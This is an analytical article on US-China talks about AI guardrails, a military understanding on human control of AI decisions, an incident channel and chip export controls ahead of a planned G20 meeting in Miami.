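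The military understanding is the one result that could restrict something the United States wants. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. A rule that put a human into every military decision would hinder that expansion. China would also give something up, because, according to Liao, its army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. If the understanding covers only the launch of major operations, neither country loses much. If China ignored this unwritten rule, which nobody can check, the United States would have little reason to keep obeying it.

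It is harder to judge what American officials revealed, because neither government has published a detailed record of the September session, and it is not known whether the exchange on testing has begun. Officials also control less of the sensitive information than a government did in nuclear talks, because private companies own the models. In May, Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. Diplomats could not have given that access without the company's help.

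China's clearest gain is international standing. It now has a regular two-country dialogue with an American Treasury secretary who calls it an AI superpower. Xi could also ask at the White House for AI to stay under human control while his host argued against curbs. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI at the same time. A government choosing between American and Chinese models might be reassured to see China ask for caution.

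But the dialogue is only partly responsible for this. Trump had been rejecting guardrails in public for weeks, so Xi could have drawn the same contrast in a speech in Shanghai. Nobody has shown that any country chose a Chinese model because of it.

The American gains are as modest as the costs. China has agreed in writing to a channel for AI incidents, and officials on both sides now know each other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The talks have made a reasonable start on that, but no publicly visible progress toward the aim Bessent set in May, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

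### What could change in Miami?

After the September summit, Chris McGuire suggested that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He said the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

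Nothing since then has clearly proved McGuire wrong. Trump and Bessent have announced joint guardrails and a military understanding, and either would go beyond the September results if the two governments wrote it down. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published text on military AI, or a definition of an incident, would be good evidence that McGuire set the limit too low. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two governments may prefer to start with something easy.

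China also has more reason to ask for chip relief in December than it had in September. It threatened countermeasures over the November rule. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is its best hope of doing so.

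Washington could still loosen the licensing rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain licences, and the Commerce Department can revise the rule before then. If it loosened the rule in return for a Chinese promise on AI safety, the critics' prediction about linkage would have come true, though a few months later than they expected.
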